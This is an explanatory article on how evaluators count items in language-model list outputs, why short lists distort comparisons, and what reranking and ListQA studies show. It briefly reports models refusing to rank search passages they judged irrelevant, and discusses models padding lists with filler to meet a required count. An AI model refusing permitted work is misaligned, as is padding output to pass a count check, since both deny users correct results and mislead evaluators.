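# Do zero-shot language models return the number of items asked for, and how do short lists distort comparisons?

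## Asking a model for a fixed number of items

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, are often asked for a fixed number of items, such as ten gift ideas, five keyphrases that describe an article, or twenty passages ranked by relevance. Researchers compare models by giving them the same requests and scoring the lists they return. These lists do not always have the requested length. A list may be short because the model left out items it could have given, or because fewer correct items exist than the prompt requested, in which case the shorter list is correct. Treating these two cases alike can distort the comparison.

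### How a model writes a list

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit set by the user. This procedure does not itself count items. The "ten" in a prompt affects the length of the list only by changing which tokens are likely, for example by making a new line more likely after item nine and an end token more likely after item ten.

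Training has a large effect on where a list stops. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models the opening of a numbered list and recorded how each output ended. Some outputs ended with an end token, some jumped to a new topic, such as a second list, and some ran on until they reached the token limit. Base models, which are trained only on general text, could rarely write anything shorter than the sequences in their training data. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, were more likely to produce an end token early, and so gave fewer facts. These models are several generations old, and the rates may not carry over to current ones, but training can still raise or lower the probability of the end token at any point in a list.

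Zero-shot prompting means giving a model an instruction with no worked examples and no training on the task. An instruction-tuned model still qualifies if its tuning did not cover the task being tested. Few-shot prompting adds worked examples. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), the zero-shot prompts contained an instruction and the case to answer, and the few-shot prompts put 100, 200 or 300 fixed examples between the two. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), zero-shot prompting works well on familiar tasks with an unambiguous output format, but fails when the model cannot infer the exact requirements from the instruction. When the task is to produce a list, a worked example shows the model a finished list and its length, whereas a zero-shot prompt usually gives the length only as a number.

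### Requested, returned and available items

In 2001 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US standards institute NIST, included questions that named a target number. NIST's *List Task* (2002) gives an example: "What are 9 novels written by John Updike?" The requested count, k, is the number of items the prompt asks for, which is nine in this example.

The returned count, m, is the number of usable items left after code parses the output and removes repeats and blank lines. If a model answers with nine numbered lines, but two have the same title and another is blank, m is seven. Usable items need not be correct, so m is still seven if one of them is an incorrect answer, such as a novel by Philip Roth. An output is a short list when m is less than k, the number of items requested.

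The available count, n, is the number of correct items that exist. Updike published more than twenty novels, so n is above twenty if the evaluator checks answers against a full bibliography. If the evaluator uses only the titles that NIST's assessors found while writing the questions, n is the number of those titles.

Of the three counts, n is usually the hardest to determine. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) studied 558 documents from datasets in which human annotators had already marked the items of interest. After they cleaned the answer lists under written counting rules, their count matched the annotators' on only 423 documents, or 76%. Each researcher then counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the cleaned lists. One matched the lists on 35 documents and the other on 38. Reference answers for factual questions can be more reliable. In *ListQA*, a benchmark of 9,045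 questions with three to ten answers each, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) audited 481 of the reference lists and found errors in eight.

Papers on few-shot prompting often use k or n for the number of worked examples, which is unrelated to the length of the output. A number in a prompt can be a target, a ceiling or a floor. A bare "nine" most naturally means exactly nine, "up to nine" sets a ceiling, and "at least nine" sets a floor. The 2001 task set a ceiling, so a response could contain fewer items than the stated number but not more.

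### Four kinds of request

A model can correctly return at most k or n items, whichever is smaller. A short list is the truthful answer if it contains all n correct items and nothing else. If it has fewer items than both k and n, the model has left out at least one that it should have given. How often each case occurs depends on the kind of request. Four kinds cover most of the comparisons in the literature: reordering a given set, open suggestions, recall of facts, and extraction from a document.

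In reordering, the prompt already contains every item. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) tested zero-shot reordering for search engines. The prompt contains numbered passages, a search query and an instruction to return only the passage numbers, most relevant first, separated by "greater than" signs. With twenty passages, k and n are both twenty, so an output with eighteen numbers is always a failure.

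Some outputs in that study were refusals to rank the passages, on the ground that none was directly relevant to the query. That may well have been true, but a refusal still fails the task, because the prompt asked which passages were more relevant than others, and weak passages can be ranked too.

A passage missing from one output can also affect the next. The researchers wanted to rank 100 passages, more than the model could take at once, so they had it order the bottom twenty, then moved up ten places and had it order the twenty there. Each later group therefore included the top ten from the group before it. A missing passage has no rank, so the code has to give it one before the next round can start.

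Open suggestions are the opposite case, because nobody can list every right answer, so n has no definite value. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran excluded questions such as "top 10 vegan restaurants in NYC" from their benchmark because they are subjective, and an answer key would have to come from one particular source, which would unfairly disadvantage models not trained on it. But New York has far more than ten vegan restaurants, so n is clearly above ten and a list of six is a failure. A shorter list is correct when the request is so narrow that too few items fit it. If a prompt restricts the model to a shop's catalogue with only four waterproof boots in the customer's size, then four suggestions are the right answer to a request for ten.

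When a prompt asks for facts, the model has to answer from what it learned in training, and n is the number of true answers that exist. Ivgi and colleagues wrote 95 questions with at most 15 answers each and prompted for 25, to see what models write once the true answers run out. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". There are five (blue, yellow, black, green and red), so a list that stops after those is truthful, although it is twenty items short. The team also asked for 25 manga by an artist they had made up, where n is zero and the only truthful list is an empty one. In the Updike question, by contrast, n is well above k, so a list of seven titles is two too short.

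A model may return too few items because it cannot retrieve the rest. The best model that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and false items. When they supplied the Wikipedia page containing the answers, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6 to 84.7. A good part of what these models leave out is therefore information they cannot produce from training alone. If a prompt asks for eight facts and eight exist, but the model can retrieve only five, an evaluator should count a list of those five as incomplete. Stopping at five is still honest, because any further items would be guesses.

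Extraction means pulling items out of a text supplied in the prompt. The value of n changes from one document to the next, while k often stays the same. Barali and Paudel give the example of an office email containing one request, for the percentage of the recipient's time that will go on certain legal matters. The prompt for Qwen3.5-9B was to list all the requests, and it included a schema, a machine-readable description of the output format, which set a minimum of three entries. The model returned the request, a sentence explaining that the figure would be a guess, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". All three lines are usable text, so m is three and matches the minimum, but only the first is a request.

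One can object that a list of one disobeys the minimum, which was also an instruction. Barali and Paudel accept that no list of true entries could have satisfied both instructions, and they decided before the main experiment that the other one should take priority. They argue that it concerns the document in hand, whereas a developer writes a schema once for a whole pipeline, before seeing any document. They add that a short list is correct data, while a padded one passes every format check and is wrong. Their last argument, which seems the hardest to answer, is that if the minimum took priority, any filler would count as correct, including invented entries. They also accept a list that marks the shortfall with a note or an "N/A", which leaves m at one because the marker is not a usable item.

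Some short lists in extraction are still errors. If an email contains five requests, the prompt asks for three and the model gives two, the model has failed. If the email contains only two requests, the prompt asks for three and the model returns one, the model was right to return fewer than three but still missed a request. An evaluator who knows only k and m cannot tell these cases apart.

### Why evaluators fix the number

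Two basic measures of a list's quality are precision, the share of returned items that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct items that the list contains. Evaluators use recall in this sense for every kind of request, not just questions that test a model's memory. If the model that can retrieve five of eight facts returns only those five, its precision is perfect and its recall is five eighths. If it adds three invented facts, its recall stays the same and its precision drops to five eighths as well. "Top-k" means the first k items of a ranked list, so precision at 10 is the share of the first ten items that are correct.

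The example shows why list length matters when comparing systems. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a 2008 textbook on search, points out that adding an irrelevant document lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, while adding a relevant one raises both. A system that returns fifty items therefore has many more chances to find something correct than one that returns ten, and the extra items can't lower its recall. When the evaluator fixes k, every system gets the same number of attempts.

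A fixed k also matches the way people see results. According to the textbook, what matters in web search is how many good results appear on the first page or the first three pages, so evaluators measure precision at 10 or 30. Similarly, a shopping app with room for five products uses a k of five. A fixed k saves labour too, because the evaluator can judge the k items on the page without estimating how many correct ones exist elsewhere.

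The third advantage of a fixed k is that scores from different systems are comparable, because each covers the same depth of list. Scores are less comparable across queries. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* describes precision at k as the least stable of the common measures and warns that it averages poorly, because the number of relevant documents, n, varies widely between queries. If only eight relevant documents exist, a perfect system scores 0.4 at a k of 20. If each list is cut at n instead of k, a perfect system always scores 1, but the evaluator has to know n.

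Evaluators can also leave the number open. By 2004, TREC's list questions had no target number, so systems given prompts such as "List the names of chewing gums" chose how many items to return. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that the questions had between 2 and 41 known answers, with an average of 8.8. The score gave precision and recall equal weight, so systems were also tested on when to stop, losing marks for stopping too early or going on too long.

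Asking every system for the same number of items, k, ensures that the comparison depends only on the items, provided that every system returns all k. If one model returns seven items and another returns ten, the first has had three fewer attempts, and the evaluator has to decide how to score the three empty places.

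## Counting what came back, and how often it falls short

An evaluator has to count the empty places in a list before scoring them. The numbers a model prints beside its items are a poor guide, because a list numbered from 1 to 10 may have only seven usable entries.

### From raw text to a usable count

Counting takes five steps: find the list in the output, split it into items, remove repeats, discard invalid items, and record the count before and after the removals. Each step needs a rule, and the evaluator should settle the rules before seeing any results, since a small choice can favour one model. Barali and Paudel, for example, developed their rules for placeholders on documents outside the study, and froze those rules and the parser before the main run.

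Models often surround the list with other text, which can make it hard to find. For outputs that should be in JSON, a standard format for structured data, Barali and Paudel's code looks in turn for clean JSON, JSON inside a marked code block, the first object that contains the list, a bare list, and a list that breaks off before its end. If it finds none of these, the output is unreadable. Unreadable outputs need to be counted separately because they may contain the items in a form that the code cannot extract.

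Splitting depends on how the code recognises the start of an item. In ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use a search pattern that looks for a line break, a number, a full stop and a space, and treats everything up to the next such number as one item. Taken literally, this pattern would skip an item on the first line of an output, because no line break comes before its number. Their code probably handles this case, since one of their printed examples is a three-item answer with no introduction, and it passed a check that requires three items. A home-made parser might not, and would then count one item too few, making a complete list look short. The number of items after splitting is the raw count.

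The next step is to remove repeats, keeping the first occurrence of each item. Barali and Paudel compare entries as text, which is quick and unambiguous but misses repeats that use a different name for the same item. An evaluator can add a list of known alternative names if needed.

An item is invalid if it breaks a rule that a program can check, as do placeholders such as "N/A", passage numbers that were not in the prompt, and products that are not in the catalogue. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025) gave 33 models a clinical expression and a list of search results, and asked for the one matching code from a classification used in primary care. They recorded separately whether the answer had the right format, whether the code existed, and whether it was among the search results. A model can pass the first two checks and fail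 the third by giving a real code that was not in the search results. The same checks work on each item of a longer list. An item that is merely wrong, like the Philip Roth novel, stays in the count.

Suppose a shop asks a model for ten board games from its catalogue. The model writes an opening sentence, which the parser ignores, and then ten numbered lines.

| Line | Text | Decision |
|---|---|---|
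| 1 | Azul | Keep |
| 2 | Carcassonne | Keep |
| 3 | Catan | Keep |
| 4 | Codenames | Keep |
| 5 | Dixit | Keep |
| 6 | Pandemic | Keep |
| 7 | Ticket to Ride | Keep |
| 8 | The Settlers of Catan | Remove: older name of the game on line 3 |
| 9 | Wingspan | Discard: not in this shop's catalogue |
| 10 | N/A | Discard: placeholder |

The raw count is ten and the usable count, m, is seven. If the code compares entries only as text, line 8 stays in the list and m is eight. The evaluator should record the raw and usable counts, along with the number of items removed at each step. Swapping the two removal steps would change the number removed at each step but not m. For example, three lines of "N/A" count as two repeats and one invalid item if repeats are removed first, but as three invalid items if invalid items are removed first.

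Code should count the returned items, rather than a model. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that seven chat models often gave the wrong total for a list they were shown. Qwen models and a Gemma model often answered with a nearby even number when the true length was odd, and Llama tended to count too low. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports better results for the Qwen3.5 family on sequences of up to twenty items. Accuracy was 78% for the version with 2 billion parameters (values set in training), 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion. Both experiments tested counting a finished list rather than writing one of a given length.

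Once m is known for every output, the evaluator can calculate the exact-count rate, which is the share of outputs where m equals k. The share of short lists and the average number of items missing from them are also worth reporting. The average of m alone can be misleading. If k is ten, and half the lists have eight items and half have twelve, the average is ten but the exact-count rate is zero.

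### Missing passages in reranking

The best evidence on short lists comes from reranking, where a model reorders search results. The prompt contains every item, so code can count the omissions without human judgement.

The 2023 study of reordering with ChatGPT counted failures over 97 queries. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, left out 280 passages, ChatGPT left out 153 and GPT-4 left out one. ChatGPT also repeated 14 passage numbers, while the other two models repeated none. GPT-4 refused to rank the passages 11 times and ChatGPT refused seven times.

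The researchers describe their figures for missing passages once as the number of absent passages and once as the number of incomplete outputs, so it is unclear which they counted. Each query took nine rounds of twenty passages, so 97 queries produced 873 outputs with 17,460 places in total. If ChatGPT left out 153 passages, it missed 0.9% of the places, but if it produced 153 incomplete outputs, 17.5% of its lists were short.

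Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, summarise the failures from that study under four headings:

- **Missing:** the model returns only some of the passages.
- **Rejection:** the model refuses the task and writes something irrelevant.
- **Repetition:** the model lists a passage more than once.
- **Inconsistency:** the model ranks the same passages differently when they arrive in another order or context.

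Inconsistency doesn't change the count, so an evaluator has to test for it separately. Qin and colleagues also tried the prompt on FLAN-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and found very few usable outputs. Some contained a single passage number, some couldn't be parsed, and others listed the passages in numerical order. A list in numerical order can be complete but useless, so a full count doesn't prove that the model ranked the passages.

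Pradeep, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (*RankVicuna*, 2023) repeated the experiment and sorted all 873 outputs by type of failure. The OpenAI models' answers varied slightly even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so the team averaged the counts over several runs. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, produced about 33 outputs with missing passages and one with a repeat. GPT-4 produced fewer than one with missing passages but about 41 in the wrong format, a category that includes refusals.

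When every failed output counts, GPT-4's failure rate was 4.9%, slightly worse than GPT-3.5's 3.9%. GPT-4 looks nearly flawless if only missing passages count. The wider measure is fairer because a refusal contains no passages, so it also falls short of the number requested.

The count of 33 incomplete outputs also bears on the ambiguous 153. If ChatGPT left out 153 passages in the original study and produced incomplete outputs at the later rate, each incomplete output would have been missing four or five passages, which is plausible. But Pradeep and colleagues had added a sentence telling the model to include all the passages, so the drop from 153 to 33 might instead be a real improvement.

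RankVicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reranking, returned a complete list all 873 times. The team trained it on rankings by GPT-3.5, after removing the roughly 12% that were malformed. Before this training, the Vicuna model it was built on failed completely at the task, often returning the passages in their original order. The team calls RankVicuna zero-shot because it was not trained on human judgements of relevance, but it was trained on the task, so it does not meet the definition of zero-shot prompting given earlier. Its perfect record therefore does not show what an untrained model will do.

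*RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with newer models. The team used RankLLM, a software package for reranking, on queries from five years of TREC evaluations, again with twenty passages per prompt. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the RankGPT prompt from the 2023 study and two alternatives, LRL and APEER. Gemini, Llama and Qwen received variations of the RankGPT prompt. The table gives the percentage of outputs in each class for some of the models.

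| Model | Correct form | Wrong format | Repeated passages | Missing passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, RankGPT prompt | 63.4 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LRL prompt | 59.0 | 12.1 | 0.1 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, APEER prompt | 22.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 75.7 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 96.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2 | 2.4 | 26.4 | 0.0 |
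| LiT5 Distill (trained for reranking) | 87.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| RankVicuna (trained for reranking) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o-mini left out passages in 28.2% of its outputs with one prompt and 75.7% with the APEER prompt. These are single runs, so the small gap between the RankGPT and LRL prompts means little, but chance variation is very unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points. A rate of missing items therefore describes a model together with a prompt. Someone who tested GPT-4o-mini only with APEER would underestimate how often it can return a full list.

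Prompt wording does not fully explain how often models omit passages. With similar prompts, GPT-4o-mini left out passages 28.2% of the time and Gemini Flash 2.0 only 1.0%. Training for the task usually helps, but LiT5 Distill, which was trained for it, still omitted passages in nearly a tenth of its outputs.

Qwen 2.5 7B instead repeated passages in 26.4% of its outputs and had none in the missing class. That zero probably understates how often it left passages out. The percentages for each model add up to 100, so each output is counted in only one class, and an output with both faults can appear under repeats alone. If a model writes twenty passage numbers and two of them are the same, it must have left one passage out. Many of Qwen's repetitive outputs were therefore probably short lists too, by the usable count. Repetition still deserves its own column because it indicates a different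 fault from stopping early.

These percentages don't show how short the lists were. An output missing one of twenty passages counts the same as one missing fifteen, although the damage to a ranking could be very different.

The count also depends on whether the evaluator takes it before or after the output is cleaned. The RankLLM package strips out extra text, removes repeats and restores missing passages, so every cleaned list has twenty entries. Counting the cleaned lists would give an exact-count rate of 100%, even for the APEER prompt. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues avoided this by analysing the original responses, which their package stores.

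All of these models date from early 2025 or before. The results show that short lists can be common and that prompts matter, but the rates may not apply to current models.

### Short answers to factual questions

ListQA, which Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran released in October 2026, provides more recent figures. Its questions come from Wikipedia tables. Simple questions ask only for a list, such as the songs by one artist that received a certain nomination. Complex questions also ask for details about each item, such as the year and the result. One person wrote each question and another checked it. The researchers tested 34 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

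The prompt states that every answer has 3 to 10 items but doesn't give the number for each question, so there is no single k from which to calculate an exact-count rate. The reference answers give the available count, n, which averages 4.67.

To score an answer, a program pairs each returned item with the most similar reference item, and a second language model judges whether each pair matches. Any unpaired item counts as wrong. The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The best F1 without extended reasoning was GPT-5.4's 36.5. With reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7.

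A low F1 can result from short lists or from wrong answers, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. One question asked in which years works performed by Dua Lipa were nominated for a choreography award, and for which works. A model gave two of the four correct answers and nothing else. Its precision was 1 and its recall was 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. A model that gave all four along with four false ones would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and the same F1.

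Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also give each answer a format score, which is the share of items with the right structure, or zero if the list has fewer than three items. The Dua Lipa answer scored zero, although both of its items were well formed. GPT-5.4 had the highest average without extended reasoning, at 87.2 out of 100. Models also lose marks for adding details to a plain list or leaving them out of a detailed one, so this average is not the share of lists that were long enough. Qwen 3 Next, for example, scored 7.8 on simple questions and 85.1 on complex ones, as a model would if it attached details to every item regardless of the question.

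The researchers' table of format errors is more useful for counting. For each of eight models, it gives the percentage of the 9,045 questions answered with a list of only one or two items, and the percentage answered with no list at all.

| Model | One or two items, standard | One or two items, with reasoning | No list, standard | No list, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
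| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29.0 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 11.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 11.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Every list with fewer than three items was too short, because the prompt asked for at least three and every question had at least three answers. Without extended reasoning, the share of such lists ranged from 6.6% to 29.0%. The true share of incomplete lists must be higher, because the table does not count cases where a model gave three items when eight existed.

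Reasoning almost eliminated very short lists in the Qwen models. In Gemma 4 31B it cut them by more than half, but answers with no list became more common, so the combined rate of the two fell only from 31.0% to 21.3%. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini returned very short lists more often, but its F1 rose from 27.0 to 36.2. The model may have left out guesses it would otherwise have included, which would make the shorter lists better, but the experiment did not test this.

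Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also compared three models before and after instruction tuning. The share of lists with one or two items rose from 3.6% to 29.0% in Gemma 4 31B, from 10.2% to 20.2% in Qwen 3.5 35B and from 6.3% to 11.0% in Qwen 3.5 9B. They suggest that tuning may make models more conservative, which would fit the early stopping that Ivgi and colleagues saw in tuned models. But the base models had five worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models had none, so the examples may explain the difference by keeping the base models' lists longer.

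Average list lengths would have hidden most of this, because a model can return too many items on most questions and too few on others. In a sample of answers checked by human graders, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.4 items per question, Claude Opus 4.7 gave 5.0 and Qwen 3.5 122B gave 7.0, all above the full benchmark's average of 4.67 correct answers. Yet across that benchmark, 6.6% of the Qwen model's lists had only one or two items. It also had the lowest precision of the three, at 16%, compared with 35% for GPT-5.4 and 39% for Claude Opus 4.7.

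### Count instructions in general tests

Benchmarks that test whether models follow instructions also include instructions with counts. The best known is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Code can check whether a model followed each instruction, so no person or model has to judge the answer. One type of instruction requires an exact number of bullet points, which the code counts. Another, which Barali and Paudel quote, is to "mention the keyword of AI at least 3 times".

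This kind of check measures only the raw count. If a prompt asks for ten bullets, seven good ones and three repeats pass, but nine good ones fail. Scoring is also all or nothing, so nine bullets score the same as two. Barali and Paudel point out that these benchmarks treat the number as a goal to meet. A high score could therefore come partly from padding.

Later benchmarks divide instructions more finely. *When Models Can't Follow* (Young, Gillins and Matthews, 2025) describes one, InFoBench, which breaks a complex instruction into simple requirements and reports the proportion that the model met. If a prompt asks for ten tips in a formal tone, each one sentence long, the number ten is one requirement among several, so a model that always gives eight tips could still score well overall.

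Young and colleagues tested 256 models in October 2025, but none of their twenty prompts asks for a set number of items. The closest prompt lists nine words, and the model must keep those that start and end with the same letter, then put them in lower case and sort them. Five words qualify, and only 8.6% of the models gave exactly the right output. A model failed if it dropped a word, kept a wrong one or sorted them incorrectly, so the pass rate doesn't show how many lists were short.

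Someone choosing a model today would want its exact-count rate at several values of k, such as 5, 10, 20 and 50, but no such rates seem to have been published for models released in 2026. ListQA includes 2026 models but sets only a range for the number of items. Barali and Paudel asked fourteen open-weight models for one, three or five items. They mainly measured how much stating a number lengthens a list when the document contains too few items, not how often a model returns k items when k exist.

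An evaluator who needs the rate of short lists will probably have to measure it, using the prompt and the values of k from the planned comparison. This takes a fairly large sample. If 10 lists out of 100 are short, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. If none are short, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about three divided by the number of lists. The true rate could therefore still be 3% after 100 lists with none short, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such lists.

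## Finding out why a list is short

The rate of short lists doesn't show why they are short, and the right response depends on the cause. If a token limit cut the list off, the evaluator can raise the limit and run the model again, but a higher limit won't help if the model ran out of items.

Seven causes of a short list are worth checking. A token limit can cut off the output, or the evaluator's own code can remove items. The model can refuse or summarise, misread the instruction, lose count, run out of items, or simply end the list early. The table lists the checks from least to most effort. Steps 1 and 2 use outputs the evaluator has already saved, and steps 3 to 5 need new ones.

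| Step | Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop reason | The output reached the token limit | The limit cut off the list |
| 2 | Raw count against usable count | The raw count is k and the usable count is lower | The evaluator's code removed items, rightly or wrongly |
| 2 | Text around the list | "And so on", or an apology | The model summarised or refused |
| 3 | Smaller k | The returned count doesn't follow k | The model misread the instruction |
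| 4 | Numbered items | The list is now full | The model lost count |
| 5 | Same k, plentiful topic | The list is now full | The model ran out of items |
| – | All of the above | The list is still short | The model ended early |

Several causes can act at once, so after fixing one the evaluator should count again before stopping.

### Check the stop reason

Services that run language models usually return a stop reason with each output, a code for why generation ended, such as the model producing its end token or the output reaching the token limit. A list that hit the limit often breaks off in the middle of an item, but it can also end on a complete line, so the code is a more reliable sign of the cause than the text. The evaluator can check by repeating the request with a higher limit and seeing whether the missing items appear.

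Some token limits are very low, such as the 40 tokens allowed in one ChatGPT keyphrase study. Others affect only a few models. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how models answer requests that would shift power, allowed 5,000 tokens per response. Only 0.44% of all responses reached the limit, but 5.37% of those in Swahili did. Two models produced 843 of the 989 Swahili responses that reached it, and without those models the Swahili rate was 0.86%. An evaluator should calculate the rate for each model, because one or two can have a serious problem even when the overall rate is low.

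Hidden reasoning can also use up the token limit. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count repeated letters and reply with a single number. Of the 45,287 replies, 2,041 hit the limit of 8,192 tokens without giving an answer, mostly because the model was still reasoning. Reasoning may likewise leave no room for a list of ten book titles, even when the limit seems generous for a list of that length.

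An empty output can have causes outside the model. In a related experiment by Dai and Fan, the service returned a content-filter code for 103 of Claude Fable 5's 244 replies, although the task was only to count digits in rows and grids. Two other models failed with a server error whenever they were told to reply with just a number, and the provider relayed the error with a success code. A program that checked only that code would have recorded an empty answer from the model.

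### Compare the raw and usable counts

If the model ended the output normally, the evaluator can next compare the raw count with the usable count, m. If m is lower, the evaluator's code removed some items, either correctly, as with the placeholder in the board-game example, or because it is too strict. Reading a sample of the removed items usually shows which. A parser fault tends to make nearly every list short by the same number, for example by always missing the first item. Running the code on a complete list typed by hand also reveals such a fault.

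Genuine repeats are a fault in the model's output, and they may become more common as lists grow. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo gave models a list and asked them to suggest missing items. With around 100 items in the prompt, the leading models of mid-2024 began to suggest ones that were already there. Sileo argues that avoiding a repeat requires attending to every item at once. The same problem could arise when a model writes a long list, since its earlier items are part of the text it works from. If so, most repeats should be near the end of the list.

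If the raw count is also below k, the text around the list may show why. A model that summarises gives a few items, then writes "and so on" or describes them as examples. A model that refuses writes that it can't do the task or that the answer would be too long.

Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) saw summaries of this kind in *LongGenbench*, where they asked models for long sets of entries, such as a plan for every floor of a 100-floor skyscraper. In the shorter version of their test, GPT-4o-mini completed 97.0% of the entries and the larger GPT-4o only 67.2%. They report that GPT-4o treated the task as too long and provided only a few examples. That is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-4o's outputs were slightly longer on average than GPT-4o-mini's, so it must have written more for each entry, and some of its outputs may have hit the 16,000-token limit that both models had. Stop reasons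 would have shown which outputs were cut off by the limit and which the model ended itself.

### Ask for fewer items

Suppose a model returns 12 items when the prompt asks for 20. The evaluator can repeat the request for 5, 10 and 15 items and change nothing else. If the model returns 5, 10 and 12 items, it can follow smaller requests but stops at about 12 when asked for more. It may be running out of items, miscounting or tending to end longer outputs early.

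The pattern is different if the model misread the instruction. "List three sights in each of four cities" asks for twelve items, but a model might give one sight per city and return four. If the evaluator changes four cities to six and the model returns six items, it is following the number of cities instead of the total requested. A model that returns five items whatever the value of k is not using the number.

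A model may also treat "ten" as a maximum. To test this, the evaluator can change the wording to "exactly ten". The wordings Barali and Paudel compared included "exactly k" and "fewer is fine". If the stricter wording produces a full list, the original prompt was probably ambiguous. The evaluator still needs to check the extra items, because the model may have padded the list to reach ten.

Each setting needs several outputs. Dai and Fan repeated their counting test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness, and the model's answers still varied from run to run. A single list of nine items and a single list of ten are therefore not enough to show that changing the prompt had an effect.

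### Number the items

Numbering a list gives the model a running count, so it only has to continue the sequence. If a list is short without numbers but complete with them, the model probably lost count in the unnumbered version. The test isn't conclusive, because numbering also changes the format and may make the model less likely to stop early for other reasons. Countdown markers use the same idea but show how many items remain.

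If a numbered list stops at seven, the model probably didn't lose count, since the count is written in the text. A jump in the numbering from 5 to 7, however, suggests that it did. Correct numbering doesn't prove that the list is complete. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) points out that reciting number words in order is a prerequisite for counting but not the same skill.

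Research on counting gives some idea of when to suspect this cause. Dai and Fan showed each model a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many there were. They started with one letter, added one at a time and accepted only exact answers. They define a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which most of its answers are wrong.

In every measurement with a clear result, the model eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 letters, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a span of about a tenth of the capacity, so a model with a capacity of 300 would go from mostly right to mostly wrong within about 30 letters. The median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023, though there were only four, and 56 for those released in 2026. In 77 models that the researchers tested with and without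 reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero.

Dai and Fan had introduced the measure in May 2026 as "stable counting capacity", in an earlier version of the study titled *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. That version covered 126 model variants and tested 16 random lengths at a time. A range counted as stable if the average error was below 5% of the length. Because this method accepted near misses, unlike the later one, the two sets of capacities aren't directly comparable.

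Most requested lists are far shorter than these capacities. A model that can count 50 letters is unlikely to lose count in a list of ten items, but it might in a list of 100. Capacity also depends on the format, as Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

Accuracy also depends on what the model is counting. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) introduced a test called WhatCounts in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*. They asked four models to count the items in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. The lists had no repeats and used a vertical bar between items. For each model, they subtracted its accuracy on the hardest kind of item from its accuracy on the easiest.

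The gap was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, the basis for the paper's headline figure of over 40%. It was about 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The researchers then tested simpler explanations. Naming the separator in the prompt changed the gaps by at most about six points. When every list had the same number of tokens, all four models still had gaps above 25 points. All the models except o3 were better at tagging each item than at counting the items, so their errors seem to come from adding up rather than from failing to tell the items apart. An evaluator who suspects that a model lost count should therefore run the numbering test on the same kind of item as the main comparison.

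In both studies, the model reads a finished list and states one number, so neither shows that a model will return too few items when it writes a list. A model writing a list has to stop in the right place, and it may be able to do this even if it would state the wrong total. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* gives some support for this. When the models it tested miscounted lists of 3 to 15 items, the researchers could still recover the true length from the models' internal activity in 85% to 96% of cases.

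The items in a written list also differ from one another, which makes them easier to keep track of. In one of Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 lost count of identical letters at about 89, but in another it kept a correct running total through 320 additions and subtractions, the longest series they tried.

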